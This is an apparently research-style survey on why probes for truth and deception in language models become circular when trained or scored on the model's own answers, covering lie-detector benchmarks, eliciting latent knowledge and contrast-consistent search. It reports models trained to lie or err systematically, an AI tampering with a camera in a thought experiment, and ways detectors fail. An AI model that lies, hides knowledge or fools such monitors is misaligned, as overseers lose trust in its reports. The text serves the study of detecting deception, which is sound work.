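# Circularity when a model's own outputs define the concepts used to audit it

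## How an audit gets its labels, and when that is circular

An audit of a language model tries to establish what information the model has learned, how it tends to behave, and whether its text accurately reflects either. Auditors can read the text and, if they have access to the model's weights, examine the computation behind it for concepts such as truth, deception or refusal. To find a concept there, they need labeled examples of it, and very often the labels come from the model under audit. Getting labels this way takes little effort and is sometimes the only option, but auditors may end up measuring how well their tool for detecting the concept reproduces the model's own description of itself.

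Suppose a user asks a model about a dangerous virus and it replies, "I do not know the answer." We can't tell from the transcript whether the model believes this, because a model without the knowledge would give the same reply. Liars' Bench, a public collection of 72,863 lies and honest replies from language models, contains many such cases. *The Geometry of Lies* (Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues, 2026) used them to test lie detectors on four models. For one model, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, 78 lies and 112 honest replies consist of exactly that sentence.

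### From activations to a score

A language model processes text in layers, and at every layer and word position it computes a long list of numbers, its activations. A list of several thousand numbers is a point in a space with several thousand dimensions. If false denials sit in one region of that space and honest denials in another, the arrow from the honest region to the false one is a direction for false denial. The simplest recipe, which *On the Robustness of LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness* (2026) sets out, subtracts one average from the other:

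d = (mean activations of the positive examples) − (mean activations of the negative examples)

To score a new reply, the auditor projects its activations z onto that direction:

s(z) = (z · d) / ‖d‖

A higher score means more of the concept. Al Zami and colleagues define z as the average over all the words in the reply.

A probe is a small classifier that learns to predict the label from the activations. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) points out that every probe needs a "labeling function", a rule that gives each input its value for the concept, and that a linear probe amounts to a vector. So a linear probe and a direction are nearly the same object, fitted by different procedures. With either one, the auditor finds only concepts that somebody has already thought of and defined well enough to label.

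The examples often come as contrast pairs, two inputs that differ only in the feature of interest. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) describes two popular sets. One combines the same true scientific facts with an instruction to be honest and with an instruction to be dishonest. The other is a single pair, the question "Are you a helpful AI?" answered once with yes and once with no. To study denials of knowledge, Al Zami and colleagues contrasted two groups of questions, 60 that the model can answer and 60 that nobody can. They wrote the same denial into the model's reply to every question, so that the wording of the reply could not distinguish the groups. The resulting direction separated lies from identically worded honest denials on two models and narrowly on a third, but failed on the fourth.

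AUROC and balanced accuracy both measure how well a detector separates positive examples from negative ones. AUROC is the chance that the detector scores a random positive above a random negative. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of positives and the share of negatives that it classifies correctly. On both measures, guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gets 1.0. Balanced accuracy depends on where the auditor sets the cutoff, but AUROC does not, so a detector with a high AUROC can still fail at a particular cutoff. At Llama's middle layer, for example, one probe scored the false denials well above the honest replies, yet it caught none of the denials at a cutoff that flags 1% of ordinary answers.

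A good score doesn't show that the model uses the direction. Steering tests this by adding the direction to the activations while the model runs, or removing it, and observing the output. In *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (2026), adding a direction for the answer that the model recognizes as correct changed the model's answer, while a matched control direction did not. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) applies all these methods to a different concept, whether a model registers that it is being tested. It derives the direction from sixteen contrast pairs, computes the AUROC on separate prompts, steers with a rescaled copy of the direction, and uses random directions as the baseline.

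### The three jobs of a label

Labels define the concept, they train the instrument, and they score the instrument. These are separate jobs, and different sources can do them.

For the false denial, the model's own assertions determine what counts as a lie. Al Zami and colleagues follow Liars' Bench in calling a statement a lie when the model asserts it but believes it to be false, and they treat what the model consistently asserts when not pressured to lie as its belief. The experimenters wrote the denial used in training and had another AI model write the questions. The scores come from the benchmark's labels, which apply this definition. Elsewhere in the same benchmark, the labels depend partly on an answer key. According to *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026), a reply counts as a lie there if the model was instructed to deceive and got wrong a statement that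 it otherwise gets right.

An audit is circular when the audited model supplies both the definition of a concept and the score. In a hypothetical audit, an auditor wants to know which of 1,000 statements a model believes and uses the model's own verdicts as labels, but 100 of those verdicts misreport its beliefs. A detector that copies the verdicts would score 100%, while one that identifies every belief correctly would score only 90%, so an auditor who picks the higher score would reject the accurate detector. Testing 10,000 statements would not fix this if the labels came from the same source.

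Using the same verdicts only for training need not cause this damage, because the auditor can still score the detector on statements whose labels come from another source. A score of 90% then suggests that the detector learned to copy the verdicts, while 97% means that it is right about some statements where the verdicts are wrong. Being able to distinguish these two cases is enough to avoid the circularity.

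Liars' Bench is partly circular. Its labels come from the model's answers in neutral conditions, and the test concerns its answers under pressure, so a detector can identify a false denial that the transcript alone would not reveal. But a model that denied the same knowledge in every context would count as honest by definition, and a detector would get no credit for catching it. The definition also assumes that the model's beliefs stay the same when the prompt changes, which Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) give reason to doubt in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*. They gave Google's Gemini a prompt saying it was Qwen, a different model, and found it very hard to get Gemini to drop the claim. They think the prompt changed Gemini's belief, in which case the false statement was not a lie. Asking the model to clarify does not help, because a model that is keeping up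 a lie can lie in that answer too.

Self-labels sometimes carry no information. In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) asked a small model whether each of 1,200 logical conclusions followed from its premises. Half were valid, and half had been made invalid by a single edit. The model answered YES every time, so an auditor could not use its answers to train a probe to tell valid conclusions from invalid ones. The researchers knew which conclusions they had edited, and a linear probe trained on labels from that record reached an AUROC of 0.964 on logical structures absent from its training data.

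### Where labels can come from

| Source | Example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Outside facts | An answer key marks statements true or false | The model may be mistaken, so truth and belief can differ |
| Construction by the experimenter | A valid conclusion, and the same one with a deliberate error | Built cases may not resemble the ones that matter |
| Human judgment | A person reads a transcript and marks it honest or deceptive | People err where they cannot check |
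| Another model | A judge model grades the answer | The judge may share the audited model's errors |
| The audited model's outputs | Its answer to the same question without pressure | What the model never expresses gets no label |
| The audited model's internal structure | A statement and its negation should get opposite values, the idea behind contrast-consistent search | Features other than truth can have the same structure |

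Labels based on outside facts break the circle, though it may still be unclear what the probe measures. Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, trained a probe on 800 true and 800 false statements and applied it to models playing historical figures. After fine-tuning, Llama-3.3-70B kept up its assigned identity in 98.4% of answers. Yet the probe's scores for falsehoods that the historical figure would have believed rose by only 0.05, on a scale where 0 is the average false statement and 1 the average true one. The scores could differ from what the model said because the probe's labels did not come from the model's text. Sturgeon and colleagues use "belief" as shorthand for what the probe and some behavioral tests show, and they acknowledge that the probe may track how coherent a statement is, or how likely it is to appear in writing.

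Labels from outside the model can also mislead when they are sloppy. In a second experiment, Villuri and colleagues had models write their own conclusions and first graded them by keyword overlap. Probes appeared to predict correctness from the activations. But keyword overlap partly reflects how an answer looks, and ten simple features of the visible text, such as length and format, predicted the labels just as well. When two judge models regraded the answers, the share counted as strictly correct fell from 15.7% to 5.5%.

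### Double dipping in neuroscience

In *Circular analysis in systems neuroscience* (2009), Kriegeskorte, Simmons and colleagues warned against a related error they called "double dipping", which means selecting part of a data set and then testing a claim on that part with the same data. They found at least one such analysis in 57 of the 134 brain-imaging papers that five leading journals published in 2008.

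Their demonstration used scans of people who looked at pictures of objects while doing one of two judgment tasks. They first used all the scans to select the points in one brain region that responded differently between conditions, then split the scans into a training half and a test half. A simple classifier identified both the task and the type of object with over 90% accuracy. They repeated the procedure on random numbers and got equivalent results. The test half was no longer independent, because the selection had kept points where random variation happened to match across both halves. When they selected points independently of the test half, accuracy on the random numbers fell to chance. On the real scans, accuracy also fell to chance for the task but stayed at about 75% for the type of object.

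Auditors of language models face the same danger, and it is worse for them because activations have thousands of dimensions. Kriegeskorte and colleagues note that a flat boundary in 100 dimensions can always separate 100 data points, whatever their labels. A probe's perfect fit to a few hundred examples is therefore not evidence that it works unless the probe also fits new ones.

Fresh data can fix double dipping because they carry fresh noise, but they don't fix a model's misreports of its beliefs, which tend to recur on new prompts. *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (Noël, 2026) shows how little new data can do about a systematic error, in this case one that came from the wording of prompts. Noël built directions for whether a model registers that it is being evaluated. Two directions built from the same wording but different test items had a cosine of 0.9995, where 1 means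 the same direction and 0 a right angle. Between different wordings of the same concept, the cosine was 0.37. He estimated that a measure of how reliably such scores compare models, which runs from 0 to 1, would rise from 0.018 to only 0.021 with unlimited items, but to 0.541 with unlimited wordings.

Neuroscience has a closer analogue of the self-label problem. Rubinov (2023), in *Circular and unified analysis in network neuroscience*, describes studies that present existing knowledge as a new discovery because nobody tested the finding against that knowledge. He estimates that the problem affected more than three thousand studies in a decade. He proposes building a benchmark model that contains the existing knowledge and requiring any proposed discovery to outperform it. In an audit, the counterpart of existing knowledge is everything that the audited model already expresses.

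### What a model knows and people cannot check

The AI safety version of this problem goes back to *Eliciting latent knowledge*, a 2021 report from the Alignment Research Center by Christiano, Cotra and Xu. They imagined a building called the SmartVault, where an AI system operates the locks and defenses that protect a diamond. The system predicts what a camera will show after each possible plan, and people approve the plans whose predicted video looks good. Some plans tamper with the camera so that the video shows a diamond that is no longer there. The system must have represented the tampering somewhere to predict that video, and the problem is how the system's owners can extract that knowledge.

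The obvious approach is to train an add-on, the "reporter", to answer questions from the system's internal computation. People supply the answers in simple cases where they are sure what happened, and hope that the reporter's answers stay honest in harder ones. Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters that would both pass this training. A "direct translator" turns what the system represents into human terms, while a "human simulator" predicts what a person would conclude from the video. Both give the same answers in every case that people can judge, so the training data cannot be used to distinguish them. They differ in the cases people cannot judge, which are the ones where the reporter is needed. If the human labelers ever make a mistake, training favors the simulator, because it reproduces the mistake.

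Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) have since proved formal versions of this worry in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. They call an answer truthful if it is true, and honest if it is the model's own best guess. If the evaluator makes mistakes that follow a learnable pattern, every system that performs optimally under that feedback will copy the evaluator. Even flawless feedback during training cannot guarantee an honest system if the evaluator would err somewhere outside training. The result covers training that depends only on behavior, so it does not rule out methods that examine a model's internals, and the paper suggests using such methods to provide the feedback. Early experiments with these methods were somewhat encouraging. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* reports on models trained to err whenever the name "Bob" appears in the prompt, and linear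 probes usually recovered the model's knowledge regardless of its answer.

If an auditor takes labels from the audited model instead of a human labeler, the instrument may learn to predict the model's output, which the auditor could have obtained directly.

### Three questions for any method

**Does the direction exist?** A fitting procedure returns a direction whether or not the model has one for the concept. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a study in which a dead salmon was shown photographs in a brain scanner and a standard analysis found brain regions that responded. In the paper's own version, 300 sentences from film reviews are passed through a network with random weights, and a simple probe still predicts their sentiment better than chance. The remedy is to run the same procedure on a randomized network and compare the results. Al Zami and colleagues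 used a control that takes less compute. They built several directions from a model's role-play of deceptive and honest characters and compared them with 1,000 random directions. On the Llama replies with identical wording, all of the role-play directions scored within the range of the random ones.

**Does the score measure only the named concept?** Let T be 1 when the concept is present and 0 otherwise, and let N be another binary feature. Klein (2026), in *Decodability Is Not Validity*, compares a score equal to T with a score equal to T + αN, where α lies between 0 and 1. Both have an AUROC of 1 because they rank every positive above every negative, but the second also depends on N. Klein found the same problem in real probes trained to detect a restaurant reviewer's opinion of the service, using reviews where that opinion usually matched the opinion of the food. Among probes of equivalent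 accuracy on one model, rewriting only the part about the food moved the service score by 54% to 83% of the gap between good and bad service. The false-denial part of Liars' Bench has a similar problem, since a rule that checks only whether a reply denies knowledge, without using activations, achieves an AUROC of 0.916 there.

The output probabilities of the model that answered YES 1,200 times contained information that its text did not. Villuri and colleagues measured the probabilities it gave to YES and to NO before it produced any text. The gap between them separated valid from spoiled conclusions with an AUROC of 0.887, compared with 0.964 for the probe, and moving one threshold raised the model's accuracy from 50% to 81%. In a larger model of the same family, the probe's advantage shrank to 0.008. A detector therefore has to outperform the output probabilities as well as the text to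 show that it finds unexpressed knowledge. If those probabilities contain no information about the answer either, the model's outputs cannot supply the labels needed to score the detector.

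## What a probe trained on the model's own answers can recover

Suppose an auditor asks a model whether each of many statements is true, then trains a probe to predict the answers from the model's activations a. Let C be 1 if a statement is true and 0 if it is false, and let B be 1 if the model answers that it is true and 0 otherwise. The auditor wants P(C=1|a), the probability that the statement is true given the activations. But with enough examples, a probe flexible enough to fit any pattern will converge to P(B=1|a), the probability that the model answers "true" given the activations. Whether the auditor can recover the first probability from the second depends on what kind of mistakes the model makes.

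### Random errors and patterned errors

Suppose first that the model gives wrong answers at random, at a rate e. It can call a statement true in two ways: the statement is true and the model answers correctly, or the statement is false and the model slips. Adding the two gives

P(B=1|a) = (1 − e)P(C=1|a) + e(1 − P(C=1|a)) = e + (1 − 2e)P(C=1|a)

As long as e is below one half, this exceeds one half exactly when P(C=1|a) does, so the auditor can set the cutoff at one half and get the same verdicts as from a probe trained on the truth. But the errors must be random in a strict sense, meaning that nothing in the activations may predict which true statements the model gets wrong, or which false ones.

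If a model judges 1,000 statements, 500 of them true, its activations may cleanly separate true statements from false ones and each topic from the others. If the model then gives wrong answers to 200 statements at random, a probe trained on its answers outputs 0.8 for every true statement and 0.2 for every false one. The probe's classifications match 80% of the model's answers and 100% of the correct answers.

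Now suppose the model instead asserts every statement on one topic, and 200 of the false statements are on that topic. The number of errors is the same, but the topic can be read from the activations, so the probe learns the rule "true, or on this topic". It matches 100% of the self-labels and 80% of the true labels. As in the earlier example of misreported beliefs, a score based on self-labels ranks the less accurate probe higher.

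Random errors can also be more common in one class than the other. If the model calls 60% of the false statements true and 10% of the true ones false, the probe outputs 0.6 for false statements and 0.9 for true ones. Every true statement still ranks above every false one, so the AUROC is perfect, but a cutoff of 0.5 marks everything as true. To place the cutoff, the auditor needs a fact from outside the model, such as the share of statements that are true.

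A misconception the model learned in training is a patterned error, and so is a lie it tells in a particular kind of situation. These are the errors an auditor most wants to find.

### When the probe cannot fit the errors

Most probes are linear, and a linear probe cannot fit every pattern. Suppose the model flips all its answers on a topic with 100 true and 100 false statements:

| Group | Statements | Model's answer |
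|---|---|---|
| True, other topics | 400 | True |
| False, other topics | 400 | False |
| True, flipped topic | 100 | False |
| False, flipped topic | 100 | True |

No linear rule on the two features, truth and topic, can fit all four groups, because the model's answer depends on truth in opposite ways on and off the topic. The best linear rule misclassifies one of the small groups, so it matches at most 90% of the self-labels.

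A probe that fits the model's own labels less closely can be more accurate about the truth. The simplest method subtracts the average activation for statements the model calls false from the average for those it calls true. Of the 500 statements that the model calls true, 80% are true, compared with 20% of the 500 that it calls false. In each group, 20% of the statements are on the flipped topic, so the subtraction cancels the topic and leaves a direction for truth alone. With a suitable cutoff, this direction classifies every statement correctly while matching 80% of the self-labels. A rule chosen to match 90% of the self-labels gets 100 statements wrong.

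However, restricting the probe to linear rules may not help when the model asserts every statement on a topic, because a linear rule can express "true, or on this topic". It may not help at the last layer either. Villuri and colleagues point out that when a model must choose between two answer words, its choice is the sign of a linear function of its final activations. One direction in those activations therefore reproduces all the model's errors, whatever their pattern, and a linear probe trained on the answers can find it.

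Researchers have studied a similar problem using a whole model instead of a probe. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) recounts that in 2023 Burns and colleagues fine-tuned a GPT-4-level model on the predictions of a GPT-2-level model. The stronger model recovered a substantial fraction of the performance gap between the two, an effect they called weak-to-strong generalization. Several later theories attribute this effect to a restriction on the stronger model. *From Linear to Nonlinear* (2025) summarizes one from 2024, in which the stronger model improves when it cannot fit the weaker model's mistakes. In others, training stops before the stronger model has fully learned those mistakes.

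*Accuracy Is Not Value* (2026) shows mathematically that the best supervisor for a given student depends on which part of the supervisor's error the student learns. The accuracy of the weak labels therefore does not by itself determine how well the student will perform. Choosing a supervisor on this basis requires some clean labels.

### Answers that a model ranks first but never gives

To show that a model holds information it does not express, researchers need a measure that applies to both its outputs and its activations. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, define one for factual questions. They collect plausible answers to a question, pair each correct answer with each incorrect one, and count how often a scoring function S puts the correct answer higher:

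K = (pairs where S(correct) > S(incorrect)) / (all pairs)

An external scoring function can use only the model's output probabilities, while an internal one can use the model's activations. The model has hidden knowledge if some internal function gets a higher average K than every external function, by a margin too large to be due to chance.

The researchers tested three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on about 1,700 questions, such as who wrote a book or which company makes a product. For each question, they sampled 1,000 answers from the model and added the correct answer if it was not among them. A judge model from a different family compared every answer with an answer key. The researchers checked 1,080 of its judgments by hand and estimated that it was more than 99% accurate.

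The internal function was a linear probe that reads the model's activations for a question and a candidate answer. It was compared with three external functions: the probability that the model generates the answer, the same probability adjusted for length, and the probability that the model marks the answer correct when asked to grade it.

One question was "Which company is Volvo B58 produced by?" The B58 is a bus made by Volvo Buses, but BMW makes an engine with the same name. Google's Gemma-2-9B gave "BMW" a probability of 0.761. In eight pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer, the correct answer scored higher in three pairs by the probability of generating it, in five by the model's own grading, and in all eight by the probe.

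The probe had the highest K for every model and every type of question. On average its K was 40% above that of the best external function, but the gap ranged from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma. In 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every incorrect one even though the model never produced it in 1,000 attempts. The probe cannot help a user in these cases, because it can only choose among answers the model has produced. Choosing the sampled answer with the highest probe score raised accuracy from 21.2% to 23.7%, while adding the missing correct answers to the candidates would have raised it to 32.0%.

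Gekhman and colleagues trained the probe on 2,000 questions that the model already answered correctly. For each question, they used the model's usual answer as the positive example and sampled until they got a wrong answer to use as the negative one. If they had simply marked the model's usual answers as right or wrong, most right answers would have come from questions whose answers the model had learned, and most wrong ones from questions whose answers it hadn't. The probe might then have detected only whether the model had learned the answer, not which answer was right. They did not test whether this happens.

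The model wrote the candidate answers in this experiment, but the researchers used an answer key to label them as correct or incorrect, select the training questions and score the probe. If the researchers had instead treated the model's most probable answer as the correct one, ranking answers by the model's probability of generating them would have scored perfectly by construction, and the experiment could not have revealed any hidden knowledge.

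### How much the outputs already contain

The definition of hidden knowledge requires comparison with every external function, but Gekhman and colleagues tried three. Asking the model to grade answers beat the other two in every setting and is much of the reason Llama's gap is small. A better way of questioning the model might narrow the gap further.

Villuri and colleagues make the stronger objection that most of what researchers call hidden knowledge is already in the output probabilities but is obscured by a badly placed threshold. In the small model that always answered YES, the gap between the scores for YES and NO averaged 4.6 standard deviations above the point where the answer would switch to NO. Adding four worked examples to the prompt moved that average almost exactly to the switching point, which raised accuracy about as much as the threshold correction described earlier. The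 researchers could make the same correction by placing the cutoff at the median gap, which required knowing only that half the conclusions were valid.

A misplaced threshold cannot explain the results of Gekhman and colleagues, because K depends only on how a function orders the answers. Villuri and colleagues also found some knowledge that the output probabilities did not fully convey. A 4-billion-parameter model misjudged 82 conclusions, and a probe trained on other logical structures classified 63.4% of them correctly. In another task, the small model had to check where an ant ends up after two or three moves on a grid. The probe reached an AUROC of 0.704, against 0.587 for the output probabilities, a wider gap than on the logic task. With four to six moves, the probe reached only 0.581, so there was little for it to recover. All of these tasks are synthetic, and the largest model has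 8 billion parameters.

A probe that outperforms the model's outputs may still be detecting something other than the model's private knowledge. In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict whether a model would answer a question correctly, using either that model's own activations or a different model's activations on the same question. Over the full test sets, the model's own activations gave no consistent advantage. Models tend to succeed and fail on the same questions, agreeing on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of mathematical ones, so a probe can do well by detecting hard questions.

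The researchers then looked only at questions that one model got right and the other got wrong. The model's own activations now had an advantage of about 5% on factual questions, but still none on mathematical questions. An auditor can run the same comparison to see how much of a probe's score comes from the question itself.

### Training where the model is truthful

Another way to avoid patterned errors is to train the probe in situations where the model makes none. Mallen, Brumley and colleagues tested this in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023), using 96 models fine-tuned from eight base models on twelve tasks. The models answer correctly when "Alice" appears in the prompt but make systematic errors when "Bob" does. In the addition task, for example, Bob's labels accept a sum only if its first digit is one too high.

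The researchers trained probes on prompts with Alice, where the model's answers agree with the truth, and tested them on prompts with Bob. The best method recovered 89% of the gap in AUROC between untruthful and truthful contexts. In a harder test, they trained the probes on Alice's easiest questions and tested them on Bob's hardest ones. The best method reached an AUROC of 0.79. A probe that follows Bob's labels gets 0.53 on this test, and one trained on correct labels in Alice's prompts gets 0.87 on Alice's hardest questions. The method therefore recovered about 75% of the difference between those two scores.

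Mallen and colleagues note that a probe trained only on Alice's prompts could track either the correct answer or whatever the model is about to say. In the middle layers the probes mostly tracked the correct answer, but in later layers they sometimes followed the model's output. The researchers therefore recommend using the earliest layer where the probe comes close to its best performance on the training context. An auditor can apply this rule without any labels for Bob's prompts, but Mallen and colleagues needed the correct answers to Bob's questions to confirm that it picks a good layer.

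*The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) shows that choosing between the two readings can go badly wrong. In a simple game, the prompt gives the model a secret bit, 0 or 1, and the user claims to be an ally or a rival. The model should tell an ally the truth and a rival the opposite. Jayabahu trained Gemma-2-9B with rewards until it lied to the rival every time, then fitted a probe for the true bit using only conversations with allies.

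On conversations with rivals, this probe had an AUROC of 0.006 for the true bit at the final layer. The prescribed answer to a rival is always the opposite of the true bit, so the same scores give an AUROC of 0.994 (1 − 0.006) for the prescribed answer. A second probe, trained on conversations with both allies and rivals and labeled with the true bit, reached 1.000 on the same activations. The first probe's 0.006 alone could mislead an auditor into concluding that the model had learned to hide the truth or had stopped representing it.

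The second probe had about twice as many training examples, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the new kind of label. The prompt also states the secret bit, and the probe may just be detecting a copy of it. The experiment shows that a score far below chance is not evidence that the information is missing. It also agrees with the earlier work about layers. In the models whose final-layer probes ranked the truth backwards, probes trained only on allies reached 1.000 at earlier layers.

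Testing the probe on additional truthful conversations would not have revealed the problem. In a variant of the game, Jayabahu compared two probes on a Llama model instructed to deceive rivals, one fitted to the prompt under test and the other to a different prompt. Both were perfectly accurate on conversations with allies, but on the same conversations with rivals, one had an AUROC of 0.080 and the other 0.986. Determining which probe to trust therefore required labeled conversations with rivals.

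### Whether an internal state can be wrong

So far, "the model knows" has meant that a probe can read the right answer from its activations. Philosophers of cognitive science usually ask for more before they call something a representation. Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, proposes three criteria for saying that a pattern of activations represents a property:

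- **Information:** the activations carry information about the property.
- **Use:** the system uses that information to perform its task.
- **Misrepresentation:** the activations can, at least in principle, represent the property incorrectly for a given input.

The third criterion is meant to explain failures. In Harding's example, the language model BERT wrongly classifies the sentence "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, possibly because it represents "waltzes" as a verb. This explanation only makes sense if representing the word wrongly is different from not representing its part of speech at all.

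Information alone can't supply that difference. *Use and usability*, a 2026 paper on concepts of representation, compares a person wearing prisms with one who sees normally. The person wearing prisms may reach left for an object on the right, yet both people's internal states carry the same amount of information about what they see. The probe with an AUROC of 0.006 is a similar case, since reversing its scores gives an almost perfect detector. But without true labels for the conversations with rivals, nobody could tell whether to reverse them.

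Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, rejects the third criterion because correct representations need not lead to success, nor incorrect ones to failure. A driver who holds an accurate map of Toronto the wrong way round will still get lost, while a driver whose map is right only about the highways will do fine on them. Yetman therefore leaves misrepresentation out of the conditions for representation. An auditor still needs to distinguish a model that has the facts wrong from one that has them right but reports them falsely, because the two problems need different remedies.

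A probe scored only on self-labels cannot make this distinction. Suppose the model's activations encode a false statement as true, and the model calls it true. The probe's reading matches the self-label, so the auditor counts a success even though the model has misrepresented the statement. If the activations instead correctly encode the statement as false but the model still calls it true, the auditor counts the probe's correct reading as the probe's mistake rather than the model's.

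Harding's test for misrepresentation requires a true label from outside the model. The researcher changes the activations so that the output of every plausible probe for the property moves closer to the true label, while the outputs of probes for other properties stay about the same. If the system's output then improves in the expected way, the original activations misrepresented the property. For BERT, the researcher would move the activations toward "noun" and check whether the model becomes more likely to accept the sentence. This requires knowing that "waltzes" is a noun. If the researcher took the label from BERT's own mistaken reading, the intervention would push the activations further toward "verb", and the test could not expose the error.

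## Contrast-consistent search: consistency in place of labels

Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, tried to find truth in a model's activations without using labels, either from an answer key or from the model's own answers. Their method, contrast-consistent search, relies on the fact that exactly one of a clear statement and its negation is true. If a model represents which statements are true, some direction in its activations should therefore give a statement and its negation opposite values. The researchers expected few other features to have this property, so they hoped that searching for it would find what the model knows even where its answers are wrong.

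### From contrast pairs to a verdict

The researchers start with a list of yes-or-no questions and turn each into a contrast pair, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" (x+) and "Are cats mammals? No" (x−). They run the model on both statements and record its activations φ at the last word. The model generates no text, so the procedure doesn't use the model's own answer.

The two statements differ in their final word, and they also differ in that one is true and the other false. The final word is the more obvious difference and would distract the search. To remove it, the researchers compute the mean activations of all the "Yes" statements, μ+, and subtract them from each "Yes" statement. They do the same for the "No" statements with their own mean, μ−:

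φ̃(x+) = φ(x+) − μ+

φ̃(x−) = φ(x−) − μ−

This step must preserve the difference between true and false statements. It does if about half of the "Yes" statements are true, because the effects of truth and falsehood then cancel out in the mean.

A linear probe next converts the adjusted activations into a number between 0 and 1, which the researchers interpret as the probability that the statement is true:

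p(x) = sigmoid(θ · φ̃(x) + b)

Here θ is the direction, b is a constant, and the sigmoid function squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Training adjusts θ and b to minimize a loss, averaged over all the questions:

[p(x+) − (1 − p(x−))]² + min{p(x+), p(x−)}²

The first term measures consistency and is zero when the two probabilities add up to one. A probe could make this term zero by assigning 0.5 to everything, so the second term rewards confidence and is small only if at least one of the probabilities is close to zero. A probe that assigns 0.9 and 0.1 to a pair has a loss of 0.01, one that assigns 0.5 to both has a loss of 0.25, and one that assigns 0.9 to both has a loss of 1.45.

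After training, the two probabilities for a new question may not add up to exactly one, so the researchers average the two estimates that the answer is yes:

p̃(q) = ½[p(x+) + (1 − p(x−))]

Contrast-consistent search predicts "yes" if the average of p(x+) and 1 − p(x−) is above 0.5. *Comparing Optimization Targets for Contrast-Consistent Search* (Fry, Fallows and colleagues, 2023) showed that this happens exactly when p(x+) is larger than p(x−), or equivalently when θ · [φ̃(x+) − φ̃(x−)] is positive. The constant b cancels, so for a given θ the prediction depends only on the difference between the representations of the two statements in a pair.

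### The original results

Burns and colleagues tested the method on ten datasets, which included reviews to classify as positive or negative, short texts to sort by topic, and questions that require common sense. They compared it with the models' own answers, counting whichever option a model gave the higher probability as its answer. They also calibrated these answers by moving the cutoff until half fell on each side, the same correction that Villuri and colleagues used.

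Across five models released by 2021, the calibrated answers were right 67.2% of the time on average, and contrast-consistent search was right 71.2% of the time. A supervised probe trained on the correct answers reached 83.7%. On RoBERTa, however, contrast-consistent search scored 62.1%, below the 64.3% for the calibrated answers. Its accuracy varied about half as much as that of the calibrated answers when the prompt was reworded.

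To test whether the method could find knowledge behind false answers, the researchers started the prompt with a series of absurd answers, including one that placed the 1992 Olympics on the moon. The accuracy of calibrated answers from UnifiedQA, a question-answering model, fell from 80.4% to 70.9%. The accuracy of contrast-consistent search went from 82.1% to 83.8%.

This result is weaker than it first appears. UnifiedQA was the only one of six models whose answers became much less accurate. A prefix of correct answers had a similar effect, so the drop may have come from the unfamiliar format rather than from imitating falsehoods. The method also kept its accuracy only in UnifiedQA's encoder, the part that reads the input. In the decoder, which produces the output, its accuracy dropped from 81.0% to 73.5%.

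An experiment with DeBERTa, a model trained to fill in blanks, gives better evidence that the method does more than copy the model's output. The researchers gave it product reviews with no blanks and placed the word "positive" or "negative" in the middle of the prompt, so its output at the last word should reveal little about the review. Predictions from that output were 71.6% accurate, while contrast-consistent search reached 93.7%. None of these experiments involved a deceptive model.

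Burns and colleagues also tried a simpler variant. It takes the difference φ̃(x+) − φ̃(x−) for each pair, finds the direction along which these differences vary most (their first principal component), and splits the questions at zero along that direction. The variant averaged 70.1%, almost as much as the full method. The researchers took this as a sign that truth is a salient feature, one that separates the activations strongly enough for a simple method to find.

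### What the answer key supplied

Training does not determine which side of the direction means "true". If a probe's two probabilities add up to one for every pair, replacing each probability p with 1 − p leaves the loss unchanged but reverses every verdict. Burns and colleagues scored both versions against the answer key and reported the higher accuracy, so a probe that was right 29% of the time would count as 71% accurate.

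For a probe that guesses at random, this choice adds only about two percentage points on a test set of 400 questions. It can add more for a probe with random weights, whose guesses are not random. If truth is salient, almost any direction correlates slightly with it, positively or negatively, and choosing the better side turns either correlation into a score above 50%. Roger (2023), in *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find*, measured the effect with untrained probes. They averaged 75% on some of the easier datasets, so 50% is the wrong baseline for this method. Burns replied that going from 75% to 95% still removes four fifths of the errors, and doubted that random probes would do so well on most models and datasets.

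Burns and colleagues proposed a way to work out which side of the probe stands for true without using labels. Suppose the probe puts "Cats are mammals" on one side and "22 + 59 = 237" on the other. If the sides stand for true and false, then one statement is true and the other is false, whichever side is which, so joining them with "and" must give a false statement and joining them with "or" must give a true one. The auditor runs the probe on the "and" statement, and the side the probe puts it on is the false side.

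The researchers described this as possible in principle but did not use it in their evaluation. The model must represent the truth of compound statements, and a probe trained on simple statements must also work on compound ones. The method also assumes that the probe has found truth. If the probe has found some other feature, it still places the "and" statement on one side or the other, and the auditor labels that side "false" with no sign that anything is wrong.

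Contrast-consistent search also relied, less visibly, on the answer key. Burns and colleagues selected their examples so that each answer was correct half of the time, which requires knowing the answers. *Ground-Truth Label Imbalance Impairs the Performance of Contrast-Consistent Search* reports that the method can fail on unbalanced training data.

Subtracting the means may be one reason. Suppose truth moves the activations by +t for a true statement and −t for a false one, and the correct answer is yes for 90% of the questions. The mean of the "Yes" statements is then 0.9t − 0.1t = 0.8t. Subtracting it leaves the true "Yes" statements at only 0.2t and the false ones at −1.8t. The variance along the truth direction falls from t² to 0.36t², so other features can more easily outweigh it. If every answer were yes, the subtraction would remove truth entirely. The calibrated answers in the original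 comparison relied on the same balance between yes and no answers, so neither method had an advantage. But an auditor with questions that nobody can answer would not know whether the correct answers are balanced.

### Any yes-or-no feature can satisfy the loss

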